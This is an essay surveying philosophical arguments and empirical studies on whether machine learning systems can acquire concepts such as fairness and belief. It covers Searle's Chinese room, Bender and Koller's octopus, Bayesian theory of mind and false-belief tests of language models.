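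In 1992 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used a story about an army network to illustrate the danger of a network learning the wrong pattern. The network had learned to tell photographs of forests with tanks from photographs of forests without them, and it did well until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is probably a legend, since nobody seems to have found the original study, but researchers have since documented many similar failures.

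This doubt about generalisation is a good argument about learning in networks trained on labelled photographs. It is less clear how far it applies to language models, since Dreyfus died in 2017, before they took anything like their present form. People with bodies and needs wrote the text these models learn from, and what they chose to mention reflects what they found relevant. Few of them complain about the colour of the plates, for example. The evidence is mixed so far. The general-purpose model in *MoVa* coped well with new kinds of text, but the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, which is roughly what Dreyfus would have expected.

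### Whether fair cases share a pattern

Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part", so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* treats him as a forerunner of particularism, roughly the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The modern argument comes mainly from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) and *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He argues that a person's view of how to live is what philosophers call uncodifiable: however carefully she writes it down, there will be cases where applying the written rules mechanically strikes her as wrong.

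McDowell also doubts that the things people describe with an evaluative word must share a feature that an outsider could see. Suppose a man who has never cared about fairness is given a list of unfair things, such as a smaller slice of cake, a teacher who marks a friend's work generously, and a change of rules halfway through a game. He can memorise the list, but he may not know whether holding a place in a queue for ten friends belongs on it, because he does not see what people mind about the other cases.

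The stronger version of this idea is the shapeless thesis. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines it as the claim that the actions a moral concept applies to have no natural commonality, meaning they share nothing that can be described without moral words. Uncodifiability supports only the claim about rules, but shapelessness, if true, would also support the claim about learning, because a learner given only non-moral descriptions would have no pattern to find.

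Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that there must be a pattern. People learn "fair" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, and other people can mostly follow what they mean. If fair things had nothing in common that a learner could detect, this shared understanding would be luck. The pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write down, but people evidently learn something from the cases they see.

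In their example, an observer first thinks that breaking a promise was wrong, then hears that it saved a life and decides that it was right, then hears that many more people died as a result and returns to her original view. A simple score reproduces these reversals, which a particularist might take as a sign that no rule is at work. An act gets 1 point for breaking a promise, −2 for saving a life and 2 for causing many more deaths, and it counts as wrong if the total is positive. The totals are 1, −1 and 1, so the verdicts are wrong, right and wrong. Real moral judgement is far messier, and the three philosophers are willing to accept that the same consideration can count in favour of one act and against another. A rule can still allow for this if it takes combinations of considerations into account.

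Their second argument against the shapeless thesis starts from the platitude that a concept applies to things because of how they are. If two divisions of a cake are alike in every other respect, one cannot be fair and the other unfair. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral on the natural. Tsu argues that it does not refute the shapeless thesis, and a small calculation suggests that he is right. If each case is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible cases. If a single coin toss settles the verdict on each, exact duplicates always get the same verdict, so supervenience holds. But someone who had learned 100,000 of the verdicts could only guess at the other 948,576, and would get about half right.

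This objection does not defeat the argument from finite learning, because people do much better than chance on cases they have not met before. But McDowell can still reply to the argument, because he holds that moral teaching works only if learners already share certain reactions, such as resentment at a slight or sympathy with someone left out. A person may then find the pattern by consulting her own reactions, and a learner without them would be in much the same position as the man with the list.

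This is a serious point against a machine that learns from bare descriptions of who got what. It matters less for a language model, whose training text also contains a vast number of reactions, including complaints, apologies and arguments over who was in the wrong. A system that can predict these reactions may be able to use a pattern that depends on them. McDowell would probably answer that predicting resentment is not the same as seeing that someone has been wronged. He may be right, but the difference has more to do with fully possessing the concept than with being able to apply it.

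Moral concepts may not be special in this respect. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that evaluative words seem shapeless because of general factors that are not specific to evaluative words. Neural networks recognise chairs even though chairs have no common outline either.

### The Chinese room

In his Chinese room thought experiment from 1980, John Searle imagines himself in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the book and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that he does everything a computer does when it runs a program and still understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

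The usual answer is the systems reply, which holds that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle plays only the part of a processor, and we wouldn't expect a processor to understand Chinese by itself, any more than a single brain cell does. Searle responds that he could memorise the book, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand a word. But if the memorised rules let him talk about food, jokes and his neighbours in Chinese, there could be understanding in his head that he can't access when he thinks in English. His own sense of being baffled is therefore poor evidence that the system doesn't understand, though the reply does not prove that it does.

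Searle meant his Chinese room argument to cover every possible program. The computer scientist Mark Bishop stresses this and explicitly extends the argument to neural networks. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), he adds that if someone told a joke in Chinese, Searle could produce a suitable response without finding it funny, whereas a joke in English would make him laugh. Bishop concludes that feeling is an essential part of understanding.

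Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, which would include answers about who was treated unfairly and where a man will look for his keys. His argument therefore concerns only full possession of a concept, and does not show that a machine cannot learn to apply one. It also leaves open how many examples it would take to learn the rules, and whether they would work on new cases.

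### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), make an argument about learning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

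This works for small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can send back praise like B's for earlier inventions, and A will supply the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A. She has two sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what someone uses the expression to convey. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a bear. A system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation between them. They compare this to training a network on Java programs, without any record of what the programs do, and then expecting the network to run one.

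Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, a question about a bear and some sticks and got nonsense. Current models give sensible advice, which counts against the example. But Bender and Koller could reply that these models were trained on much of the internet, which includes a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from.

A better reply is that the text a system sees is evidence about the intents it doesn't see, since what people write depends on what they believe, want and notice. Scientists likewise use effects to learn about things they cannot observe. Beckmann and Queloz's argument from prediction therefore applies to intents too. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), add that a large part of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and text shows many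 of those relations.

The reply works better for some concepts than for others. Much of the meaning of "unfair" lies in its links to merit, need, promises and complaint, and people write about these links constantly. Attributing a belief to someone depends on what that person has seen or heard, which stories usually mention. But someone who writes that her stomach tightened relies on the reader to know what that is like, and the text does not convey the feeling. The octopus argument also applies only to systems trained solely on text. Many current models also learn from images, and post-training on people's ratings gives them some information about which answers people wanted.

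### Mathematics, rocks and geometry

Bishop has two further arguments that are meant to apply to every computer. One comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Let A be a procedure that contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops, and suppose that A is sound, so that it never gives a wrong verdict. Number all the computations that take a single number as input, and write C_p(n) for the p-th computation applied to n. A(p, n) stops only if C_p(n) never does. Now take the case where p and n are the same. A(n, n) is itself a computation on a single number, so it appears somewhere on the list, say in place k. This gives

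A(k, k) = C_k(k)

If A(k, k) stopped, then C_k(k) would never stop. But A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation, so C_k(k) never stops, and A cannot establish this. A mathematician who knows that A is sound can work this out, so A does not contain all her methods.

The argument fails if mathematicians do not know that their procedure is sound. They may be following one too complicated for anyone to identify, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose has further arguments against the idea that they follow an unknown procedure, and Bishop notes that critics of the whole approach disagree about where the mistake lies. But a trained network is the sort of system whose procedure nobody can certify as sound, and judging a division unfair is not much like proving a theorem.

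Bishop's own argument is about feeling, and he calls it "dancing with pixies". Suppose a robot feels something whenever its program runs through a certain series of states. If the inputs are known in advance, the series is fixed, for example Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3. A digital counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3. If we match 0 and 1 with Q1, 2 with Q2 and 3 with Q3, the counter has run through the same series as the robot. We could match a rock's states in the same way, since its exact physical state keeps changing. So if running through the right states were enough for feeling, every rock would have feelings. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program can feel anything merely by running.

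Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers reply that the counter does not run the program. Given a different input, the robot would have done something else, but the counter would have gone on counting. Bishop has answered that the parts of a program that never run should make no difference to what a robot feels while the other parts are running. This exchange matters for whether a machine could have the sensation that comes with a gut feeling, but has little bearing on whether it could learn to tell when people have one.

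Another of Bishop's objections does concern learning. Classical neural networks represent things as points in a space, where any two points are a definite distance apart. Bishop argues that things in the world are often too vague or too different in kind to be represented this way, and asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be. But a space with thousands of dimensions does not need a single ordering. "Banana" can be near "door" as a physical object and far from it as food. The averaged word codes that beat the expert lists in Nguyen and colleagues' test were points in such a space.

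Bishop grants that a machine can often do a job without deep understanding, but he predicts that such machines will be unable to transfer knowledge smoothly between subjects. He also predicts that chatbots will stay prone to failures like that of Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. The Chinese room does not support this prediction, because Searle converses perfectly in Chinese without understanding it. Since his lack of understanding does not affect his performance, a lack of understanding cannot by itself explain why a chatbot performs badly.

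### Mysterianism

Colin McGinn is the clearest defender of the claim that science could never explain a concept. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, a view that others call mysterianism. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds cannot form the concept of that property, much as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn calls this limit cognitive closure, and it is always relative to a kind of mind.

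McGinn reaches this conclusion by elimination. Introspection gives people access to their own consciousness but not to the workings of the brain. Observation gives them access to the brain, but only as an object in space with parts and activity, and nothing they observe there looks like the link between the brain and consciousness. He also thinks they can't infer the link the way physicists inferred atoms, because such inferences only produce more concepts of the same general sort as the observations they explain. That step is probably the weakest, since physics has reached some very strange concepts from ordinary observations.

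Even if McGinn is right, his argument has little bearing on whether people or machines can learn concepts such as belief. People already have and use the concept of consciousness. According to McGinn, they lack an explanation of the thing it refers to. His original argument concerns conscious experience, so it applies to the felt side of a gut feeling but hardly at all to predicting where a man with a false belief will look. He later extended the idea to other philosophical problems, including how thoughts and words can be about things, which is relevant to belief. But that would still be a limit on explaining how a thought can be about keys, and people attribute such thoughts to one another without that explanation.

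### What still counts against learned systems

Polanyi's argument from tacit knowledge, Dreyfus's from the regress of rules and McDowell's from uncodifiability count only against hand-written programs. Railton treats such unspoken skill as a reason to prefer learning. Mysterianism counts against neither kind of program, unless someone expects the program to come with an explanation of consciousness. Searle's argument and Bishop's argument about feeling, if they succeed, apply to learned systems as much as to hand-written ones. But they would show only that a system cannot fully possess a concept, not that it cannot agree with people's judgments or generalise to new cases.

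The remaining arguments are Dreyfus's doubt about generalisation, the version of McDowell's argument in which learners need shared reactions, and Bender and Koller's claim about text. None of them shows that fairness or belief is unlearnable in principle, because people learn both. According to each, a certain kind of training leaves out something people rely on, whether a body, a set of reactions or contact with the things words refer to. If that is right, a system trained without it should do well on cases close to its data and fail on unfamiliar ones in ways that people would not, which experiments can test.

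## The case that data needs built-in structure

People who take a middle position in this debate expect scientists to be able to describe concepts such as belief and fairness, and machines to be able to acquire them, but they doubt that a general learning method could get there from data alone. When a system fails because it lacks something people rely on, they think its designers will have to build that in. This could be a framework for thinking about other minds, or a way to distinguish what someone did on purpose from the unintended results.

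Learning theory gives some idea of how much built-in structure can reduce the data required. The bound that gave about 139,000 labelled cases for a rule of 10,000 bits gives only about 1,450 if a designer already knows the rule's general form and leaves the learner 100 bits to work out. But if the designer has the form wrong, the correct rule is not among the candidates, and no amount of data will lead the learner to it. This may partly explain Sutton's bitter lesson, that built-in knowledge helps for a while and then progress stalls.

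### Start-up software

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrast systems that learn which inputs go with which labels (pattern recognition) with systems that work out what causes what (model building). Model building also lets a system explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead and plan. The paper treats human intelligence as mostly model building, and argues that it develops so quickly because infants have some "start-up software".

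Part of this built-in structure is intuitive physics. Infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight, so they do not have to relearn this for every new task. The other part is intuitive psychology, an understanding that people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches someone play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen is trying to get rewards and avoid harm. She can then tell good objects from bad ones by what the figure approaches, without playing herself. A system that saw only moving shapes would need far more examples to learn the same thing.

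Lake and colleagues do not say whether infants are born with intuitive psychology or learn it early. If infants learn it through some general method, then data is enough, and the lesson for designers is only that machines should learn about people before they learn about video games. The paper also limits its claims to machines meant to learn as people do. It makes a good case that a machine without intuitive psychology will learn slowly, but a weaker one that such a machine could never learn what a belief is.

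### An inborn moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, makes the stronger claim that part of morality is inborn. He models his theory on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which children can learn any human grammar because they start with the principles that all grammars share. Mikhail thinks children likewise start with a moral grammar, a set of principles that they apply without being able to state them.

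In Mikhail's theory, people first turn a description of an action into a kind of tree, with the aim at the top, the means leading up to it and the side effects branching off. When someone diverts a trolley onto a side track to save five people, turning the trolley is the means, and the death of the one man on that track is a side effect. When someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, his body is the means. People then apply rules to the tree. One forbids harming someone as a means, and another permits harm as a side effect if the good outweighs it and no better option exists. This explains why most people approve of diverting the trolley but reject the push. Mikhail argues that children distinguish means from side effects too early, and with too little teaching, to have learned to do so.

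In the loop version of the trolley problem, hitting the man is a means of stopping the trolley, yet most of Railton's students approved, which is hard to reconcile with this theory. In a large online survey that Mikhail published with Marc Hauser and others in 2007, a little over half of the respondents approved in a loop case of this kind, compared with nearly three quarters when a heavy object behind the man would have stopped the trolley anyway. The distinction between means and side effects therefore seems to affect people's judgements, but less than it would if they applied it as a strict rule.

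Even a perfect fit would not show that the grammar is inborn, because a set of rules can describe what people know without explaining how they came to know it. Railton's evidence suggests that children have more to learn from than Mikhail assumes. The theory also deals mainly with harm and barely covers questions of fairness, such as how two children should share a cake.

### How children go beyond their data

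Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist and philosopher who studies how children learn, says that babies show abstract structure from the start but that this structure changes with experience. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, she rejects both the view that abstract knowledge is innate and the view that it is only statistics. Her alternative, which psychologists call rational constructivism, is that children build theories of the world and revise them in light of evidence, roughly as scientists do.

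Gopnik (2017), in *Making AI More Human*, uses a suspicious email to show the difference a theory makes. A journal with a strange name invited her to write an article. A filter that had learned the usual signs of spam, such as Nigerian addresses and million-dollar prizes, would have found none of them. But she knew that spammers exploit greed, that academics are greedy to publish, and that some journals charge their authors. She concluded from this one email that the invitation was probably a scam, and the same reasoning let her imagine scams she had never seen.

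She also describes a 2015 program that learned to recognise unfamiliar handwritten characters. Its designers, who included Lake and Joshua Tenenbaum, gave it a general model of how people draw characters with pen strokes. After seeing one example of a new character, the program could infer the strokes, recognise other versions and draw its own. It did much better than deep learning on the same data. But its designers had to work out the right set of hypotheses for it in advance, and it worked only on characters. Gopnik says that children, like this program, learn from one or two examples, but that they also form concepts nobody gave them.

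She thinks children manage this partly by experimenting. In the interview she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs it, picks it up and turns it over to see what happens, and hardly tries to eat it. A child can learn about fairness this way too, for example by handing her brother the smaller piece and seeing whether he protests. Someone who only reads about quarrels has to rely on other people to have tried the experiment and written down the result.

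Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, presents the contrast through three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. The golem, a clay figure from Jewish legend, comes to life and escapes its maker's control. She told the John Templeton Foundation that much of the talk about AI resembles this tale, but that the tale does not capture what current systems do. She prefers stone soup, a folk tale in which hungry travellers claim to make soup from stones and persuade villagers to improve it with their own food. In her version, quoted in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (lmorchard, 2025), technology executives promise intelligence from a magic algorithm, then add that it would be even better with some text and images. The users then contribute everything they have put on the internet.

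The story's point is that a language model's apparent intelligence comes largely from the people whose work it learned from. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares such models with writing, print and other earlier ways of passing on information, rather than with intelligent agents. On this view, a model might pass on the concept of fairness very well but could not have come up with it.

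The experimental support for this view is modest. In 2023 Gopnik and two doctoral students asked children aged three to seven to find substitutes for missing tools. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The right choice was the teapot, because its base can be traced. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* reports that children were correct about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4. That gap was small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

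Precup (2026) tested exploration directly in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, using a "blicket detector", a device that certain objects activate. Adults chose which objects to test. Under some rules one object was enough, and under others it took several together. People usually find the second kind of rule hard to discover when they can only watch, but they did substantially better when they could run their own tests. Some of the best language models came close to human accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently. These models could therefore work out a cause that nobody had told them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only pass on what people know. Their inefficiency, however, is what Gopnik would expect.

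In the 2025 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that newer models reason, prove theorems and make minor discoveries that were not on the internet. Gopnik replied that they have picked up patterns of reasoning from text and reproduce them in new contexts. But people also learn to reason partly by picking up patterns from others. If a model can use these patterns to reach results that nobody had before, it is unclear what comparing it to a library still rules out.

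### Inferring a belief with Bayes' rule

Bayesian theory of mind is an attempt to write intuitive psychology down as a program. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Tenenbaum developed it from about 2009. The program works backwards from what someone does to what she probably believes and wants:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is how likely each combination of belief and desire was before she did anything. The term before it is how likely she was to act this way if she had that belief and desire. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probability of each combination after seeing her act.

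Suppose a woman wants chocolate, which could be in a blue cupboard or a green one. An observer has no idea which she thinks it is in, so each possibility starts at 0.5. People usually go where they think the thing they want is, but not always, so the programmer sets the chance of that at 0.9. She walks to the blue cupboard. The two possibilities now have these weights:

She thinks it is in the blue cupboard: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

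She thinks it is in the green cupboard: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.5 gives 0.9, so one action has raised the probability that she thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard from 0.5 to 0.9.

The inference is weaker if the observer is also unsure what she wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want chocolate or tea, and she knows the tea is in the blue cupboard. The four combinations of belief and desire each have a starting probability of 0.25. In three of them, she has a 0.9 chance of going to the blue cupboard. In the fourth, she wants chocolate and thinks it is in the green cupboard, so the chance is 0.1. If she goes to the blue cupboard, the probability that she thinks the chocolate is there is (0.225 + 0.225)/0.7, or about 0.64, because she may have gone there for tea.

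A small addition lets the program handle false beliefs. Suppose she put the chocolate in the blue cupboard and left the room, and her son then moved it to the green one. The programmer adds a rule that people change their beliefs about where things are only when they see something, and sets the probability that she still thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard at 0.95. If she wants chocolate, the chance that she goes to the blue cupboard is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The calculation does not use the chocolate's real location, so the program correctly predicts that she will look in the wrong place.

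Baker and his colleagues used a richer version, in which a hungry student looks for a food truck. He walks past a Korean truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds a Lebanese one, and goes back to the Korean truck. Most people infer that he was hoping for a third, Mexican truck, which was not there. The program inferred this too. Across many such scenes, its estimates of what the student wanted matched people's closely, while its estimates of what he believed matched somewhat less well.

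In the cupboard example, the only thing that came from data was that the woman walked to the blue cupboard. The programmer supplied the idea that beliefs and desires cause actions, the list of beliefs and desires she might have, their starting probabilities, the 0.9 and the link between seeing and believing. Some of this could come from data. A programmer could film a few hundred people looking for things in cupboards and estimate how often they go to the place where they last saw the item. But the program would not discover from the films that people have beliefs, because it has a place for beliefs before it sees any films.

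Much of the credit for the concept therefore belongs to the programmer, as Bennett and Gobet objected about hand-entered facts. But the program is evidence against the claim that the concept of belief is beyond science, because it encodes part of that concept precisely enough to predict what people will infer. Its gaps are also easy to see. If "sees something" means being in the room when it happens, the program will give the wrong answer about a woman who watched her son through a security camera. Someone has to notice the problem and add a rule for cameras, then perhaps one for mirrors and another for gossip.

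### Belief graphs attached to a language model

Language models already contain a lot of everyday knowledge, including about cameras and gossip, so some researchers combine them with explicit structure. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues described SymbolicToM, a method that keeps a separate graph of what each character in a story believes. If a character believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, a link in that character's graph might connect "chocolate" to "blue cupboard". Other graphs record what one character thinks another believes. After each event, the program updates only the graphs of characters who witnessed it.

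If someone asks where the mother will look for the chocolate, the program finds her graph, picks out the parts of the story that fit it and passes only these to the language model. Everything she missed has been removed, so the model only has to work out where the chocolate is, without reasoning about her point of view. With this help, the models of the time did much better on false-belief stories without further training. Their performance also held up better than that of models trained on the test when the form of the stories changed.

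Here the designers built in the idea that each person has her own picture of the world, and relied on the language model to understand ordinary English. The method still uses a simple rule about who witnesses what, so it could fail when a character is in the room but asleep. It shows that built-in structure can repair a specific weakness, but it doesn't rule out that a model without the graphs could overcome that weakness through training.

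### Structure that comes from the data

Lake, the first author of the 2016 paper, has since co-written one of the best replies to it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now do many things that once seemed to require symbols, meaning separate elements that a system combines by rules, as in logic or grammar. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Traditional networks gave no reason to expect this, so they concluded that these networks were poor models of the mind.

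Modern language models combine familiar parts in new ways. About 67% of the sentences produced by even GPT-2, from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. This ability matters for belief because people can nest mental states inside one another without any fixed limit, as in "he believes that she knows that it's raining". Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain, since a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour in ways it should not.

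They also discuss inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. Suppose a child hears that it was fair for Ann to get the biggest slice because she baked the cake. The child might conclude that whoever does the work deserves more, or that Ann deserves more. Researchers used to think that only explicit symbols could give a machine humanlike biases. But networks can acquire them through meta-learning, in which they get better at learning by practising on many small problems. After such training, a network can pick up the rules of a new artificial language from a handful of examples.

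So nobody needs to write the structure into the network, but it still has to come from somewhere, and the paper acknowledges that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems generated. The researchers used formal rules to produce the practice problems for the artificial languages, and language models learn from text by people who use grammar, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and his co-authors conclude that symbols remain a good description of the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks may be a better description of how it solves them.

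A nativist could consistently hold that people have an inborn concept of belief and that a network can learn this concept from the stories people write. On this view, people would never have written those stories without the inborn concept.

Griffiths and his co-authors also see a large difference in efficiency between people and models. People need an estimated 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, while developers routinely train models on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child needs are less impressive. The researchers take this as evidence that such models lack humanlike inductive biases, at least before training has given them some.

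### What people still supply

Even when nobody hand-codes any features, people make choices that affect what a language model learns about fairness. They choose the architecture, which is the general design of the network. Most language models are transformers, in which each piece of text can draw on information from other pieces. This helps a model work out who "she" is in a story about unequal pay, but the design contains no information about pay. People also choose the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve. Predicting the next piece of text is a general objective that isn't specific to fairness.

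The choice of text matters more. A model that learned mostly from court judgments would represent fairness differently from one that learned mostly from arguments between flatmates. When people label the examples, the instructions they are given also matter. Mformer, for example, could not learn from its labels to tell equality from proportionality, because its designers had merged the two. Delphi, a system for answering moral questions, relied on annotators' verdicts about everyday situations.

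In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, tested how much post-training can change a model. They altered three small open models that had been through safety training, each in two separate ways. One intervention removed some of the effects of the safety training. The other pushed the model's internal activity towards its state when it agrees that it is conscious. The team then asked the original and altered models 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans.

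Both changes moved the models' answers towards human ones. On a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes", the original models averaged −0.73 when asked whether there is life after death, compared with +0.61 for people. Removing some effects of safety training raised this to −0.07, and pushing the models towards claims of consciousness raised it to +0.53. To compare the full spread of answers to each question, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

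Σ p_human log(p_human / p_model)

which adds up over the possible answers and is zero when people and the model give each answer equally often. Across all 95 questions it fell by an average of 0.31 after the removal and 0.83 after the push, with the largest fall from the push on questions about values.

The word "restores" in the paper's title overstates the result. The team also had the models rate how far various things have minds, from 0 to 10. The original models gave technological objects an average of 1.88, almost the same as the 1.86 from 500 Americans. That average rose to 3.66 after the removal and 6.82 after the push. Ratings for chatbots and natural objects also rose well above the human averages. The original models were clearly too low only for animals, at 4.04 against a human average of 6.25, and the removal brought them closer, to 5.59. The changes may therefore have made the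 models more likely to say yes to questions about minds and spirits, which moved some ratings closer to human ones and others further away.

"Belief" in this study mostly means belief in God, ghosts and the like, rather than the concept people use to predict where someone else will look. Removing some effects of safety training changed scores on two tests of theory of mind by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points, neither distinguishable from no change. But Kim and colleagues report that the models they tried at the start of the project did get worse at such tests when developers suppressed the models' claims to be conscious, while later releases did not. Theory of mind may therefore be separable from claims to be conscious in current models, but not in every model.

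The study suggests that post-training can change what a model endorses without changing much of what it understands about people. For example, a model that denies there is an afterlife still needs the concept of one. Similarly, a model might learn from text what people call unfair, then learn in post-training which complaints to endorse. In that case, its verdicts on fairness would be a poor guide to what it had learned from text. The study does not settle this, because none of its 95 survey questions tested whether a model could tell a fair division from an unfair one.

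### Training on what a child gets

The most direct test would be to train a general network on roughly what a child experiences. Gopnik mentions that Michael Frank at Stanford already records some of what babies see and hear by fitting them with small head cameras. Researchers could train two networks on such recordings, one with a general design and one with intuitive psychology built in. They could then test both on false beliefs and unfair treatment in situations unlike any in the recordings.

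If the general network did as well as a child, it would be hard to argue that a learner needs an inborn concept of belief. The recordings would include adults talking about what people think and what is fair, but children hear this too, so the comparison would be reasonable. If only the network with built-in psychology succeeded, Lake and his co-authors would have good evidence for their start-up software. If both failed, Gopnik could say that the networks had only watched. The next step would be to let them act, since two learners with the same starting structure may learn different things if only one can run its own experiments.

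If one general network learned about beliefs from a child's experience, that would show that a general method can do it, but if the network failed, another general method might still succeed. Neither result would explain how people first came to have these concepts, when there was no one to learn them from. To study this, researchers might start a group of artificial agents with no human text, give them scarce resources to share, and see whether they come to track what the others know or to punish those who take too much.

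## Belief: what the behavioural tests show

Belief is the easiest of the three concepts to test, because a story can specify exactly what a character has seen, so there is usually one right answer about what he will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test, the false-belief task, in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong.

In one version, David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge to chill it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. Where does he think it is?

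The right answer is the garage, although the wine is in the fridge. Someone who keeps track only of where things really are will say "the fridge", as many three-year-olds do. To answer correctly, a person must also keep track of where David thinks the wine is, and not update that when Marta moves the bottles. One right answer is weak evidence, because a person who always names the first hiding place would also say "the garage". Researchers therefore add a version in which David watches Marta move the wine. Only someone who takes account of what David saw will say "the garage" when he missed the move and "the fridge" when he watched it.

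Language models began to do well on such stories around 2023, and researchers immediately began to argue about what this meant. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount the main steps of the argument in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty new false-belief tasks, written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. It solved roughly 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, since she cannot see inside, believes that it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but critics objected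 that its training data probably included the published tests. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on a set of tests that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch.

### How far word statistics go

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the task to ask how much of people's understanding of belief a learner could get from text. Their 192 passages were 16 versions each of 12 stories like the one about David. The versions differed in whether the character saw the move, which place was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence was about where he "thinks" the object is or where he "looks for" it. Every passage mentioned both places twice, so counting mentions would not give the answer.

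The team gave each of 41 models a passage with the last word missing and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. Positive log odds mean that "garage" is more probable than "fridge". If a model's predictions depend on what David saw, the log odds should be higher when he was out than when he was at home.

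The log odds shifted reliably in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. If the more probable place counts as the model's answer, average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%. The 613 people in the comparison group, who each completed one passage, scored 82.7%. Presumably all of them had the concept of belief, so even people who understand it well can answer wrongly when reading quickly.

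Scores rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model ten times the size of the best one would just about match people. But the team also tested seven other models, most with 70 billion parameters or slightly more, and none scored above 73.4%, so size alone may not be enough to match people.

A second analysis tests more directly whether language statistics are enough. For all 41 models, the model's log odds for a passage predicted people's answers much better when combined with whether David saw the move. If people answered only from the kind of word patterns that a model learns, adding that information would not have improved the prediction.

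Trott and colleagues also found that people chose the original hiding place more often when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". On average, the models did too, and the size of the effect in people was in the middle of the models' range. Word patterns could explain this effect, since writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false. By contrast, what David had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. Models apparently learn from text that "thinks" suggests a mistake more readily than they learn to keep track of who saw what.

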